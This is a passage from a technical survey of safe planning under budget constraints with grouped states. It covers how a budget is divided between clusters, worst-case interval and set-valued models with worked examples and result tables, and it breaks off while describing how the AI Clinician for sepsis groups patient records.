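| Schmid and colleagues | Positions, accumulated effort and actions, to a grid | Finite horizon, bounded state space, Lipschitz density | No bound | Safety falls by at most $ThV\Delta$; none after tightening, if a safe enough policy exists |

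Each "none" in the last column depends on a tightened constraint, so that guarantee doesn't apply to a problem without slack. McMahan's method still works for such a problem, but its policy may exceed the budget by $\varepsilon$. If the user can't accept any excess, none of these theorems provides a policy.

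## Dividing a budget between levels of a plan, 2022 to 2026

When clusters share a budget, what one uses is unavailable to the others, so the best plan within each cluster depends on the rest of the route. Feyzabadi and Carpin could raise a budget but did not say how to divide it among the clusters.

### Why an even split can be wasteful

Suppose an inspection robot has to cross clusters A and B with a total expected cost of at most 10. The table lists its local plans.

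| Cluster | Local plan | Cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cross directly | 0 | 0 |
| A | Inspect the boiler | 8 | 40 |
| B | Cross directly | 0 | 0 |
| B | Inspect one valve | 2 | 12 |
| B | Inspect two valves | 5 | 15 |

If each cluster gets a budget of 5, the robot can't inspect the boiler and earns only 15, all of it in B. If A gets 8 and B gets 2, it earns 52. Randomising under the even split lets the robot inspect the boiler on five trips out of eight, which raises the expected reward to 40, still less than 52.

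Boutilier and Lu (2016), in *Budget Allocation using Weakly Coupled, Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, treat the best local reward as a function of the local budget. For deterministic policies this is a step function, since extra budget adds no reward until there is enough for a better plan. Randomising between plans makes the function concave, so the planner can give each unit of budget to the process where it adds the most reward. In the example, the first two units go to B and add 6 each, and the next eight go to A and add 5 each, which gives the split of 8 for A and 2 for B.

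Boutilier and Lu proved that this greedy rule is optimal for processes linked only by a shared budget on average spending. They had in mind an advertiser with many web users who react independently of one another. Clusters on a map are more closely connected, because the exit a robot takes from A determines where it enters B, and a different route might avoid B altogether.

The staircase can also have very many steps. Boutilier and Lu's upper bound on their number grows exponentially with the length of the plan. With four actions and two possible outcomes per action, the bound exceeds a billion for a plan of ten decisions. McMahan prevents this growth by rounding the remaining budget.

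Planning is harder still under other kinds of shared limit. In *Risk-Aware Conditional Replanning for Globally Constrained Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, De Nijs and Stuckey (2020) consider agents that share a resource such as power or bandwidth. They prove that optimal planning is PSPACE-hard, and therefore also NP-hard, even if the agents are otherwise independent.

### Computing each cluster's trade-offs in advance

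If the local curves are small enough, a planner can compute them all before it chooses a route. *Pareto Curves for Compositionally Model Checking String Diagrams of MDPs* (2024) does this for problems built from connected components. Its method stores each component's trade-off curve and reuses it wherever that component reappears.

*CHiPS* (Hentges, Budd and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to robots. A robot travels between locations and can service each one, which earns a reward but uses time or energy. A state records the robot's position and which locations it has serviced, so 40 locations give $40\times2^{40}$ states, or about 44 trillion.

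CHiPS groups the locations into clusters. For each pair of entry and exit locations in a cluster, it computes the Pareto-optimal policies, meaning that no other policy is at least as good in both reward and cost and better in one. Each of these policies becomes a single action at the upper level, with its own expected reward and cost. The upper level only needs to record the robot's position and which clusters it has finished. With five clusters, the 44 trillion states become $40\times2^5=1{,}280$, although the planner also has to solve the local problems.

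In the inspection example, the upper level would receive the five local plans in the table and could combine them for any budget. If the budget rose from 10 to 13, the planner could switch to two valves and the boiler, for a reward of 55, without solving the local problems again. CHiPS itself has no budget and returns a set of complete policies with different trade-offs, from which the user can choose one whose expected cost is low enough.

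Hentges and colleagues proved that the expected reward and cost predicted for every upper-level policy equal their true values in the ground problem. The method introduces no constraint error because the planner never averages over the states of a cluster. Each local policy runs from a known entry to a known exit. If the robot drifts into a neighbouring cluster on the way, the policy brings it back, and the local problem includes the expected cost of the return. The guarantee requires a correct model of the robot's movements.

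It also places no limit on the lost reward. Once the robot has finished with a cluster, it can pass through again but can't service any more locations there. A direct planner could service a location in one cluster, cross the border to service a neighbouring location, and then return to the first cluster for the rest.

Hentges and colleagues compared CHiPS with a planner that solves the whole problem directly. In two synthetic tests, an underwater vehicle collects data from sensor beacons. The other tests use a map of an offshore wind farm and the locations of monitoring stations in an Australian national park. The last column of the table compares the areas under the two trade-off curves.

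| Problem | Locations | Direct planner, seconds | CHiPS, seconds | Share of the best area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beacons, data near one source | 10 | 26 | 24–39 | 99% |
| Beacons, data near one source | 15 | 2,309 | 51–77 | 98–99% |
| Beacons, data in a few places | 15 | 1,736 | 53–64 | 99% |
| Wind farm | 15 | 1,939 | 39–50 | 92–98% |
| Monitoring stations | 40 | Too large | 333–407 | Unknown |

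The ranges cover different numbers of clusters. With ten locations, clustering helped little, and some clusterings were slower than the direct planner. With 15 locations, CHiPS was up to 50 times faster. The area is an average over all time limits, so the loss at a particular limit could be more than the 8% that the lowest figure suggests. The largest problems, where clustering is most useful, had no direct solution to compare with.

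### Searching over ways to divide the budget

Hong and Williams search directly for a good division of a single budget, since a user with only one budget doesn't need the whole trade-off curve of every cluster. They group actions over time into activities such as "go to door 1". Each activity is one step at the upper level and is itself a CMDP over the cells of one room. The designer supplies the rooms and activities, and the planner keeps the ground states within them.

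In their example, a robot has to leave a burning building with six rooms as fast as possible while keeping its expected fire damage within a budget. Each door is locked with probability 0.1, in which case the robot has to go another way. The planner weights the damage of each activity by the probability that the robot will perform it. If the robot needs a detour only when one particular door is locked, a detour with an expected damage of 5 uses 0.5 of the budget.

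The search uses branch and bound:

1. The planner starts with a range of possible budgets for every activity. Together these ranges form a box of possible divisions.
2. It computes an optimistic estimate for the box, assuming that each activity performs as well as its highest budget allows but uses only its lowest.
3. It also combines actual local policies into a complete plan and checks the plan's true expected damage. If this is within the budget, the plan is ready to use.
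4. It splits the most promising box in two and repeats the process, until the best plan found is close enough to the best remaining estimate.

In the inspection example, one box contains the divisions that give A between 0 and 5 and B between 5 and 10. With deterministic policies, A cannot earn anything with a budget of 5, and B can earn at most 15. Once the planner has found a plan worth 52, it can skip every division in that box.

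Every plan the search returns is feasible in the ground problem if the model is correct and each activity starts from the positions in which the previous one ends. Given enough time, the search also comes as close as desired to the best deterministic policy within the given set of activities, but only if the planner solves every local problem exactly.

Hong and Williams tested the method on a building with 18,644 states and seven different budgets. A standard solver took 127 to 405 seconds to find the best deterministic plan. Their planner found a feasible plan in at most 20% of that time in every case, usually in 20 to 30 seconds. The table shows how much longer the evacuation took under their planner's plan than under the best plan.

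| Damage budget | Shortest expected evacuation | Excess after 20% of the solver's time | Excess after 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 145.71 | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 0.1 | 145.64 | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| 1 | 145.11 | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| 2 | 144.70 | 0.35% | 0.35% |
| 5 | 143.48 | 1.19% | 1.19% |
| 8 | 142.68 | 1.74% | 0.45% |
| 10 | 142.18 | 0.04% | 0.04% |

The paper's text gives 1.19% as the worst result at 20% of the time, but its figures include a result of 1.74% at a budget of 8.

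These percentages make the differences look smaller than they are, because the budget has little effect on the evacuation time in this building. Raising the budget from 0.01 to 8 shortens the evacuation by only 3.03 units of time. A plan that takes 1.74% longer than the best one takes about 145.2 units, so it achieves less than a fifth of that reduction. After half the time the solver took, the planner had achieved almost four fifths of it. The experiments used the fastest approximation for the local problems, and the proof of optimality doesn't cover that approximation.

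Hong's doctoral thesis, *Risk-bounded Programming using Constrained, Hierarchical, Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2023), extended the approach to commercial flights from departure to arrival. The planner produced its first safe plan in a twentieth of the time the best existing method needed, and soon afterwards found one within 1.6% of the optimum.

### Passing on the rest of the budget

Hong and Williams divide the budget before the robot moves. A robot that is unsure of its position may do better to divide it later, since it will learn more on the way. *Constrained Hierarchical Monte Carlo Belief-State Planning* (Jamgochian, Buurmeijer and colleagues, 2023) presents a planner called COBeTS, which chooses among ready-made controllers, such as "find out where you are" or "go to the goal", and chooses again whenever one finishes. COBeTS therefore groups actions over time but does not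 group states.

At each choice, COBeTS simulates many possible futures from its current belief and builds a tree of controllers and their outcomes. Like CARL, it puts a penalty on cost and adjusts the penalty as it searches. With a total budget $B$, the controller that starts at step $t$ receives

$$\frac{B-\text{discounted cost so far}}{\gamma^t}.$$

Dividing the remaining budget by $\gamma^t$ expresses it in terms of costs at the current step. If $\gamma=0.95$ and the robot has used 0.04 of a budget of 0.1 in ten steps, the remaining 0.06 becomes a budget of about 0.1 again for the next controller.

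Planning with controllers makes the tree much smaller. With ten branches at every step, a plan of 12 steps has $10^{12}$ possible paths. If each controller lasts four steps and also has ten branches, there are only $10^3$. Jamgochian and colleagues use this argument instead of reporting running times.

They proved that the whole plan stays within the budget if every controller respects the budget it receives. Formally, a controller respects its budget only if the budget covers both its own expected cost and the cost of everything that follows.

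For example, suppose the total budget is 1 and there is no discounting. The first controller costs 2 half the time and nothing otherwise, so its average cost is 1. When it costs nothing, the planner still has a budget of 1 and gives it to a second controller, which uses all of it. When it costs 2, the second controller gets nothing. The average total is $0.5\times2+0.5\times1=1.5$, although each controller stayed within its own budget on average. To keep the average total within 1, the planner would have to reserve part of the budget for the second controller in advance, or not pass on what the first controller leaves unused.

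Jamgochian and colleagues tested COBeTS on four problems. In the first, a robot on a line has to locate itself near a light without entering a forbidden zone just beyond the light. The second involves storing carbon dioxide underground with a budget for leaks. In the other two, a robot vacuum cleaner finds its way with a bumper or a laser sensor. The table compares COBeTS with two planners that choose individual actions.

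| Problem | Runs | Reward, COBeTS | Reward, better of the other two | Cost, COBeTS | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot and light | 100 | 68.6 | 5.9 | 0.027 | 0.1 |
| Carbon storage | 10 | 3.40 | 1.51 | 0 | 0.000001 |
| Vacuum cleaner, bumper | 50 | 5.73 | −3.76 | 0.038 | 0.1 |
| Vacuum cleaner, laser | 50 | 5.23 | −4.55 | 0.020 | 0.1 |

The rewards are clearly higher. In the vacuum-cleaner problems, the other planners couldn't look far enough ahead to find the goal, so they wandered and lost a little reward at every step. The planner that earned 1.51 in carbon storage also leaked an average of ten times the budget.

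The cost results are less certain. Ten runs without a leak can't show that the expected leak is below 0.000001, and the standard error of the 0.038 figure is as large as the figure. In a separate test, the first robot could use only controllers that met the condition on cost. COBeTS stayed within the budget after very little search, while one of the other planners needed many more simulations.

The plan's quality depends on the controllers, which someone has to write. If the controllers don't respect their budgets, COBeTS steers the search towards safer choices but can exceed the budget when it has little time to plan.

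### Accepting only actions that a local policy can carry out

*Realizable Abstractions* (Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti, 2025) groups both states and actions. The upper level contains clusters of states, and actions such as "go to cluster 3". Each action has a predicted reward and a predicted chance of reaching each neighbouring cluster. The planner may rely on an action only if some policy inside the cluster can achieve these predictions, within a tolerance, from every state where the agent might enter.

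The predicted probability of reaching the next cluster is discounted, so it also depends on how many steps the agent takes. In an example with $\gamma=0.95$, the agent needs 11 steps from one entry, for a discounted probability of $0.95^{11}\approx0.57$, and 21 steps from another, for 0.34. If the upper level predicts 0.6 and the tolerance is 0.09, the prediction is acceptable for the near entry but not for the far one.

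The prediction would have to fall to 0.43 to be acceptable for both entries. But the upper level must also be optimistic, meaning that it never predicts less than a local policy can achieve, and here that requires at least 0.57. Without this requirement, a prediction of zero would always be acceptable. No single prediction meets both conditions, so the designer has to change the clusters or accept a tolerance of 0.23. If the two entries lead from different clusters, the upper level can store a separate prediction for each, because its transitions may depend on both the previous and the current cluster. The averaged models in the first section lose this information.

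Let $a$ be the largest shortfall in the reward of a crossing, $b$ the largest shortfall in a discounted probability, and $K$ the number of clusters. Without the paper's normalising factor, the predicted total reward exceeds the true one by at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left[a+\frac{bK}{1-\bar\gamma}\right],$$

where $\bar\gamma$ is the discount factor at the upper level. If the upper level is optimistic, the same bound limits the loss compared with the best ground policy. The number of ground states doesn't appear in it and can even be infinite.

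With three clusters, both discount factors at 0.95, $a=0$ and $b=0.01$, the bound is 12, while the highest possible total is 20. With $b=0.03$, the bound is 36, which is uninformative because it exceeds that total. A lower $\bar\gamma$ reduces the bound, but Cipollone and colleagues show that $\bar\gamma$ can be lower only if crossings take many steps and rewards are rare. If every crossing takes at least ten steps, $\bar\gamma$ might be as low as 0.6, which would reduce the bound from 12 to about 1.5.

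The planner finds a local policy by solving a CMDP that maximises the reward inside the cluster, subject to a minimum discounted probability of moving to each neighbouring cluster. These constraints determine where the agent goes and how soon, but they don't limit a resource such as fuel. The ground problem has only a reward, so the guarantee doesn't cover a budget.

Adding a guarantee on cost would require upper limits on the probabilities as well as lower ones. An agent that reaches the next cluster sooner or more often than predicted can't lose reward, because rewards are never negative, but it can incur more cost there.

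Cipollone and colleagues also give a learning algorithm, RARL, which runs a separate CMDP learner for each upper-level action. When a learner detects that the predicted reward is too high, RARL lowers the prediction and plans again. They prove that the number of poor episodes is polynomial in the relevant quantities. But RARL can't correct errors in the clusters or the predicted transitions, and they report no experiments.

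### Learning how much to allocate

In some recent methods, the upper level learns by trial and error how to divide the budget. *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Multi-Year Asset Management Under Budget Constraints* (2025) plans maintenance for many assets that draw on the same annual budget. The upper level chooses what fraction of the budget to spend, and the lower level solves a knapsack problem to choose repairs within that amount. The plan therefore never exceeds the annual limit or the limit over the assets' whole life. Earlier hierarchical methods in this field only discouraged overspending with a penalty.

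*Learning Multi-Timescale Abstractions for Hierarchical Combinatorial Planning* (2026) divides a budget among subgoals of different lengths. The upper level chooses a subgoal, then draws a whole-number allocation between zero and the remaining budget. It learns from the reward that follows and from a search over possible next steps. No allocation can exceed what remains, but the learned division may not be close to the best one. In the inspection example, a planner that learned to split the budget evenly would stay within the limit on every trip but earn 15 instead of 52.

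## Worst-case models that keep a safety guarantee, 2000 to 2026

A plan's safety depends on how accurately the planner predicts the cost of each cluster, however well it divides the budget between them. Averaging over the ground states in a cluster can understate that cost. The alternative is to store the full range of behaviour of those states and choose the policy that does best in the worst case within that range.

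### Ranges instead of averages

Givan, Leach and Dean introduced such models in *Bounded-parameter Markov decision processes* (2000). A bounded-parameter model has a lower and an upper limit for each reward and each transition probability. If only the transition probabilities have ranges, later papers usually call it an interval model. For a cluster $k$, an action $a$ and a next cluster $l$, the limits are the lowest and highest probabilities among the ground states in $k$:

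$$\underline P(l\mid k,a)=\min_{s\in k}\sum_{s'\in l}P(s'\mid s,a),\qquad \overline P(l\mid k,a)=\max_{s\in k}\sum_{s'\in l}P(s'\mid s,a).$$

The planner imagines an adversary who picks the actual probabilities at every step. They must stay within the limits and add up to 1. Let $v_t(k)$ be the lowest probability of staying safe for $t$ more steps from cluster $k$. It starts at 1 for safe clusters and stays at 0 for unsafe ones. One robust update is

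$$v_{t+1}(k)=\max_a\ \min_{p}\ \sum_l p(l)\,v_t(l),$$

where $p$ runs over all the distributions that the adversary may pick.

Suppose a robot moves forward from a corridor and can end up in one of three clusters.

| Next cluster | Range of probability | Lowest chance of staying safe from there | Worst-case probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 0.5–0.8 | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| Doorway | 0.1–0.4 | 0.90 | 0.3 |
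| Stairs | 0–0.2 | 0.40 | 0.2 |

To find the worst case, the planner gives each cluster its minimum probability, which uses up 0.6. It then hands out the remaining 0.4, starting with the most dangerous cluster. The stairs take 0.2, which is their maximum, and the doorway takes the other 0.2. The result is

$$0.5\times0.99+0.3\times0.90+0.2\times0.40=0.845.$$

Sorting the clusters by danger is enough to find this minimum, so the planner doesn't have to solve a linear program at every update.

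If waiting in the corridor has a worst-case chance of 0.86, the planner waits. An averaged model with probabilities of 0.65, 0.25 and 0.1 would predict a 0.909 chance for moving forward, so the robot would move forward.

### Worst-case cluster weights

In *RAAM* (2014), Petrik and Subramanian let the adversary choose the cluster weights instead of the transition probabilities. This gives the adversary less freedom than in a bounded-parameter model, where it can combine the lowest reward of one ground state with the worst transitions of another. Choosing weights keeps each ground state's reward paired with that state's own transitions.

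A parameter $\omega$ limits how far an adversary can move the weights from those the designer chose. Suppose a cluster has four ground states with equal weights, and one step of planning gives them values of 2, 6, 8 and 10. With $\omega=0$, the cluster is worth the average, 6.5. With $\omega=0.5$, the adversary can shift a weight of 0.25 from the best state to the worst, lowering the cluster's value to 4.5. With $\omega=2$, the adversary can put all the weight on the worst state, and the cluster is worth 2.

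At $\omega=2$, the predicted reward of a cluster-level policy is never higher than its true reward, because the policy's actual visits to the ground states correspond to one of the weightings the adversary could have chosen. The planner picks the policy with the highest worst-case prediction, so that policy's true reward is at least the worst-case prediction for the best policy. The loss is therefore no larger than the amount by which the model underestimates the best policy, however much it underestimates the others.

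Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest difference in value within a cluster under the best policy that acts alike throughout each cluster. Compared with that policy, the planner loses at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

The corresponding bound for ordinary averaging is $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. With $\gamma=0.95$ and $\varepsilon=2$, that bound is 1,520 and the new one is 40. Unlike Van Roy's similar bound, the new bound doesn't require cluster weights based on how often the policy visits each state. It doesn't include any reward lost because the states in a cluster have to share an action.

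In the four-state example from the section on lost value, averaging made the planner stay at $B_1$ and incur a charge at every step. A worst-case planner assumes that an agent staying in cluster B is at $B_1$ and incurs the charge, so it leaves at once and loses no value.

Petrik and Subramanian balanced a simulated pendulum using 1,600 clusters and a discount factor of 0.99. Both the robust planner and averaging solved the ordinary task. They then added a reward for a tilted position that only a poor policy can collect. As this reward grew, the robust planner's results were much more stable than those of averaging. They designed the test to provoke errors about poor policies, so it doesn't measure how often such errors matter in practice. One update of all the clusters took 8.8 milliseconds with the robust planner and 8.7 with averaging.

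The paper covers only rewards, but its argument also applies to costs. If the adversary chooses the weights that maximise the cost, no cluster-level policy can have a higher cost in the ground problem than the model predicts.

### Why the safety bound holds in the ground problem

The safety bound for interval models can be proved by induction on the number of steps remaining. The bound is clearly correct with no steps left. Suppose it is correct for $t$ remaining steps, so that from every ground state in cluster $l$ the robot stays safe with probability at least $v_t(l)$. For any ground state in cluster $k$ with $t+1$ steps remaining, the true probabilities of reaching each cluster lie within the stored ranges, so they are among the distributions that the adversary could pick. The true chance of staying safe is therefore at least the minimum over those distributions, which is what the robust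 update computes, so the bound is also correct for $t+1$ steps.

Gracia and Lahijanian (2025), in *Beyond Interval MDPs*, call a model sound if it has this property: for every safe ground state and every action, the true distribution over next clusters is one that the model allows. Soundness depends on several assumptions:

- The ranges cover every ground state in the cluster, including states that the system rarely visits.
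- A cluster that contains any unsafe state counts as unsafe.
- The controller always knows which cluster the system is in.
- The planner knows the dynamics and the distribution of the noise, and the noise at each step is independent of earlier steps.

When states are continuous, the planner also has to calculate the set of states reachable from a whole region in one step. If it can't do this exactly, it can use a larger set that is certain to contain the true one. The guarantee still holds, but the ranges become wider.

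A budget on expected collisions works the same way, with the adversary maximising the total. If the worst-case total is within the budget, the policy is feasible in the ground problem. A worst-case model adds a margin only for the clusters that a policy visits, and only as much as the ground states in them differ, whereas tightening the budget applies the same margin to every policy.

### The price in the warehouse

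In the warehouse zone from the first section, one cell in 100 is dangerous. A worst-case model replaces the zone's average risk with a range from 0 to 0.5 collisions per step.

| Route | True expected collisions | Lowest prediction | Highest prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route, 10 steps | 0.5 | 0 | 5 |
| Detour, 14 steps | 0 | 0 | 7 |

The budget is 0.1, so the planner rejects the zone, although the detour is safe. If there is no way round the zone, it finds no plan. The model guarantees only a $0.5^{10}\approx0.001$ chance of crossing in ten steps without a collision.

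The prediction is so high because the adversary can put the robot in the dangerous cell at every step. No real route does this, but the model doesn't record where in the zone the robot is. The averaged model's plan was five times over budget. Worst-case planning instead keeps the robot from crossing the zone, which is safe but leaves the parcel undelivered.

### Splitting clusters where the bounds disagree

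The planner can also calculate an upper bound by using the most favorable probabilities in each range instead of the least favorable. The true value lies between the two bounds, so the gap between them measures the uncertainty that clustering introduces. If the gap at the starting state is too large, the planner splits the clusters with the largest gaps, recomputes their probability ranges from the ground data and plans again.

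In the warehouse, halving the zone produces one half with no risk and another whose risk ranges from 0 to 0.5. After three halvings, the cluster containing the dangerous cell has at most 13 cells, and a detour may already fit through the clusters known to be safe. At most seven halvings isolate the dangerous cell, even if its location wasn't known in advance. The zone then has at most eight clusters instead of 100 cells.

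A cluster can have a large gap even when it isn't too coarse. A corridor of identical cells that leads only into the zone has the same gap as the zone, and splitting the corridor would not help. A good rule therefore has to separate uncertainty that arises inside a cluster from uncertainty about what comes next.

*Approximate Policy Iteration for Markov Decision Processes via Quantitative Adaptive Aggregations*, by Abate, Češka and Kwiatkowska, splits clusters by a different measure. Its planner averages within clusters but tracks an error bound for each one, based on how much the cluster's ground states differ in reward, transitions and current value. The planner splits every cluster whose error bound exceeds a threshold, then evaluates the policy again. The method controls the error in the predicted reward but has no separate constraint on cost. The paper also describes earlier work that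 models the choice of ground state as a two-player game and uses the gap between lower and upper bounds to judge the clusters.

### Overlapping clusters and set-valued models

An interval model can allow combinations of probabilities that no ground state has, even when its ranges are correct. Gracia and Lahijanian illustrate this with a system whose noise they divide into five equally likely parts. From a given region, the first part of the noise leads to region 1 or 2, the second to region 2 or 3, and so on, up to the fifth, which leads to region 5 or 6. In each case, which of the two regions the system reaches depends on where in the given region it starts.

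No part of the noise is certain to lead to a particular region, so every lower limit is zero. The upper limits are 1/5 for regions 1 and 6, which only one part of the noise can reach, and 2/5 for the others. The adversary can therefore assign probability 1/5 to region 1 and 2/5 each to regions 2 and 3. This is impossible in the real system, because part 5 of the noise always leads to region 5 or 6.

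One remedy is to add limits for groups of regions, such as "at least 1/5 for regions 5 and 6 together". The groups can overlap, so region 5 can also belong to a group with region 4. These limits rule out many impossible combinations, but the planner has to solve a linear program for every update.

The other remedy is a set-valued model. It has a fixed probability for each set of regions, here 1/5 for each of the five pairs, and the adversary chooses only where the system lands within the set. Let $P_W(c)$ be the probability of part $c$ of the noise and $Q_c$ the set of regions it can reach. For a given action, the worst case is

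$$\sum_c P_W(c)\,\min_{l\in Q_c}v_t(l).$$

The planner looks up the worst region in each set and averages the results, with no linear program.

Suppose the chances of staying safe when starting in regions 1 to 6 are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The worst-case chance under the set-valued model is $(0+0.2+0.4+0.6+0.8)/5=0.4$. The table compares this with the other two models.

| Model | Worst case | Best case |
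|---|---|---|
| Ranges for single regions | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Ranges for single regions and overlapping pairs | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Set-valued | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The overlapping pairs still allow an impossible combination, with 1/5 each on regions 1, 2 and 5 and 2/5 on region 3. Two parts of the noise would have to end in region 3, but only the second and third parts can reach it, and the second has to end in region 2. Gracia and Lahijanian proved that, for the same regions and the same division of the noise, a set-valued model never gives looser bounds than an interval model with overlapping groups, however many groups the designer adds.

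They compared the models on two simulated wheeled robots that must reach a target without hitting anything, and on a heating system that must keep four rooms within a safe temperature range. The table gives the average gap between the upper and lower bounds on the probability of success, and the minutes needed to compute the bounds and, for the robots, a controller.

| Test | Regions | Gap, interval | Gap, overlapping | Gap, set-valued | Minutes, interval | Minutes, overlapping | Minutes, set-valued |
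|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, 2 dimensions | 901 | 0.156 | 0.099 | 0.083 | 0.6 | 3.7 | 0.7 |
| Robot, 2 dimensions | 5,626 | 0.048 | 0.023 | 0.020 | 16.9 | 56.7 | 4.5 |
| Robot, 3 dimensions | 27,001 | 0.497 | – | 0.260 | 6.8 | Over 360 | 24.4 |
| Four rooms | 20,737 | 0.150 | 0.102 | 0.021 | 1.1 | 110.2 | 6.8 |

In the four rooms, the set-valued model reduced the gap to a seventh of the interval model's, but it took six times as long and used almost three times as much memory. For the robot in three dimensions, it raised the average guaranteed chance of success over 100 random starting regions from 0.48 to 0.71. In simulation, the robot succeeded about 90% of the time with either controller. A user who requires a guaranteed 0.8 would still reject the set-valued controller, even though it probably succeeds that often.

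### When refinement leads to the best policy

Grouping states into smaller regions doesn't always tighten the bounds. *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions* (Gracia and Lahijanian, April 2026) gives a condition under which it does. A model's ambiguity is the greatest Wasserstein distance between any two distributions that the adversary can choose for the same action in the same safe region. If the ambiguity goes to zero as the regions shrink, the lower and upper bounds both converge to the highest achievable probability of success, and the controller becomes optimal.

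Set-valued models meet this condition. If $\eta$ is half the diameter of the largest region and the noise is divided equally finely, the ambiguity is at most

$$(4L+2)\,\eta,$$

where the Lipschitz constant $L$ limits how fast the next state changes with the current state and the noise. Halving the regions therefore halves this limit. The planner can keep refining until the bounds differ by less than any chosen tolerance, and it will always finish. Gracia and Lahijanian assume a finite number of steps and actions, a bounded safe set, and enough noise that the next state has a bounded probability density. The result covers tasks with several stages as well as simple safety. Their algorithm makes all the regions smaller, but the theorem also covers adaptive splitting as long as every region eventually shrinks to zero.

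The usual interval models for nonlinear systems, which count the regions that each part of the noise can reach, have no such guarantee. The counterexample is a system that must reach a goal in one step and does so with probability 0.5. Its dynamics stretch distances, so the states in one region always spread over at least two regions after a step.

Suppose the noise has four equally likely parts. Two lead into the goal and two lead elsewhere, and each can end in either of two small regions that no other part reaches. The model gives each of these eight regions a probability range of 0 to 1/4. The four regions inside the goal can therefore have any total probability from 0 to 1, and so can the four outside. The model's bounds on the chance of success are then 0 and 1, which rule nothing out.

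If the regions are half as wide and the noise is split into eight parts, the goal contains eight regions. Each has a probability range from 0 to 1/8, so the total can again be anything from 0 to 1. The regions and the sets that the noise can reach shrink together, so the overlap never disappears. A set-valued model gets the right answer with the original four parts, because two of them lead to pairs of regions entirely inside the goal, which makes the probability exactly 0.5.

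In a test with one heated room, the temperature had to reach a band around 21 degrees within 20 steps without leaving the range from 19 to 22. The set-valued model reduced the gap to within 2% after eight refinements, while refining the interval model did not reduce it. In a second test, a cart had to reach a charging station, and the interval bounds were nearly 0 and 1 over much of the map.

Refining an interval model can still help despite this result. In the 2025 tests, smaller regions reduced the interval gap for the robot in two dimensions from 0.156 to 0.048. Gracia and Lahijanian also limit the finding to this way of building the ranges. For some simpler systems, such as linear ones with additive Gaussian noise, planners can calculate the tightest possible range for each transition, and then interval models converge too. In a finite ground problem, splitting every cluster into single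 states makes the ranges exact but removes any savings from aggregation.

### Shrinking the safe region

A planner can also allow for differences within a cluster by moving the obstacles instead of widening the probability ranges. *Maximizing Reach-Avoid Probabilities for Linear Stochastic Systems via Control Architectures* (Schmid, Choi and colleagues, January 2026) developed this approach for linear systems, such as a simplified model of a quadcopter that must reach a target without touching any walls.

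The planner divides the map into cells and simulates the vehicle only from the centre of each. Consider a second vehicle that starts elsewhere in the same cell, with the same noise and the same control inputs. In a linear system, the noise and the inputs cancel when we subtract one path from the other, so the distance between the two depends only on the starting difference. If the cell has radius $\rho$ and one decision lasts a time $\Delta$, the distance never exceeds

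$$r=e^{\lVert A\rVert\Delta}\,\rho,$$

where $\lVert A\rVert$ measures how strongly the dynamics can stretch a difference. If the path from the centre stays at least $r$ away from every wall, all the other paths from that cell miss the walls too.

The planner therefore shrinks the safe region and the target by $r$ and keeps only the cells that lie entirely inside them. The second vehicle may also land in a different cell from the first, so the planner uses the worst value among the cells near the landing point. To keep the inputs equal, the onboard controller calculates them as if the vehicle had started from the centre of its cell. Schmid and colleagues proved that the computed probability of success is then a lower bound on the true probability.

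The quadcopter has 12 state variables, far too many for a grid. The controller brings it to rest at the end of each 2.5-second step, and the noise affects only its horizontal position, so the planner needs a grid in just two dimensions. The planner chooses among 100 commands at each of 40 steps. Recording the simulated paths took about ten hours, and planning took about 72 minutes per map.

| Map | Computed lower bound | Success in 100 simulated flights |
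|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.995 | 0.91 |
| Letters as obstacles | 0.720 | 0.59 |
| Zigzag | 0.003 | 0.44 |
| Balls | 0.000002 | 0.10 |
| Labyrinth | 0.003 | 0.40 |

On the last three maps, the bound is nearly useless. Any passage narrower than $2r$ disappears from the shrunken map, and in a long, narrow passage the planner repeatedly assumes the worst neighbouring cell. Smaller cells would help but would need more computation.

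On the first two maps, the quadcopter's success rate fell below its supposed lower bound. Schmid and colleagues attribute this to sampling error, since they estimated the transitions from 200 recorded paths per command and the success rate from 100 flights. Sampling error from the 100 flights can't be the main cause on the simple map. A true success rate of 0.995 would produce about one failure in 200 flights, but nine of the 100 flights failed. Most of the error must therefore come from the estimated transitions. The planner may also have made it worse by choosing the best of 100 commands in every cell, which favours commands whose recorded paths happened to turn out well. The theorem assumes exact transition probabilities, and taking the worst case over the cells doesn't protect against errors in those probabilities.

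A second experiment added a constraint, requiring the quadcopter to stay close to the centre of the map while keeping a minimum probability of success. The planner combined the two aims by giving success a fixed weight. At one weight, the total penalty for distance fell from 3,509 to 1,367, and the simulated success rate fell from 0.91 to 0.86. Schmid and colleagues warn that their theorem may not apply to this version. For constrained problems, they refer to 2019 work by Hahn, Hashemi and colleagues, which extends interval models to several objectives and computes the trade-offs between them.

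## Grouped states in intensive care and aircraft collision avoidance

In medicine and aviation, a planning error can kill people. Researchers have closely examined two planners in these fields that group states. The AI Clinician recommends drug doses for patients with sepsis, and ACAS X tells airline pilots when to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft.

Neither the intensive care model nor the collision avoidance model is a CMDP, because both handle safety through a penalty in the reward for each death or near-collision, with no budget. Suppose the penalty is 10,000 points for a near-collision and 1 point for an alert to the pilot. The planner then issues an alert whenever doing so lowers the chance of a near-collision by more than 1 in 10,000, but nothing limits the risk that remains. Both models are still relevant to constrained planning, because a cluster that understates a danger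 does so whether the danger is penalized or counted against a budget.

### How the AI Clinician groups patients

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but the best doses are uncertain. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues built a planner from past hospital records in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). It works as follows:

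1. It divides up to 72 hours of each patient's record into 4-hour steps and summarises 48 variables in each step. It averages heart rate, for example, and adds up urine output.
2. It groups the steps into 750 clusters of similar measurements with the k-means method, which assigns each step to the nearest of 750 centres and moves each centre to the average of its members until the clusters settle.
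3. It divides the doses of each drug into five levels, which gives 25 possible treatments.
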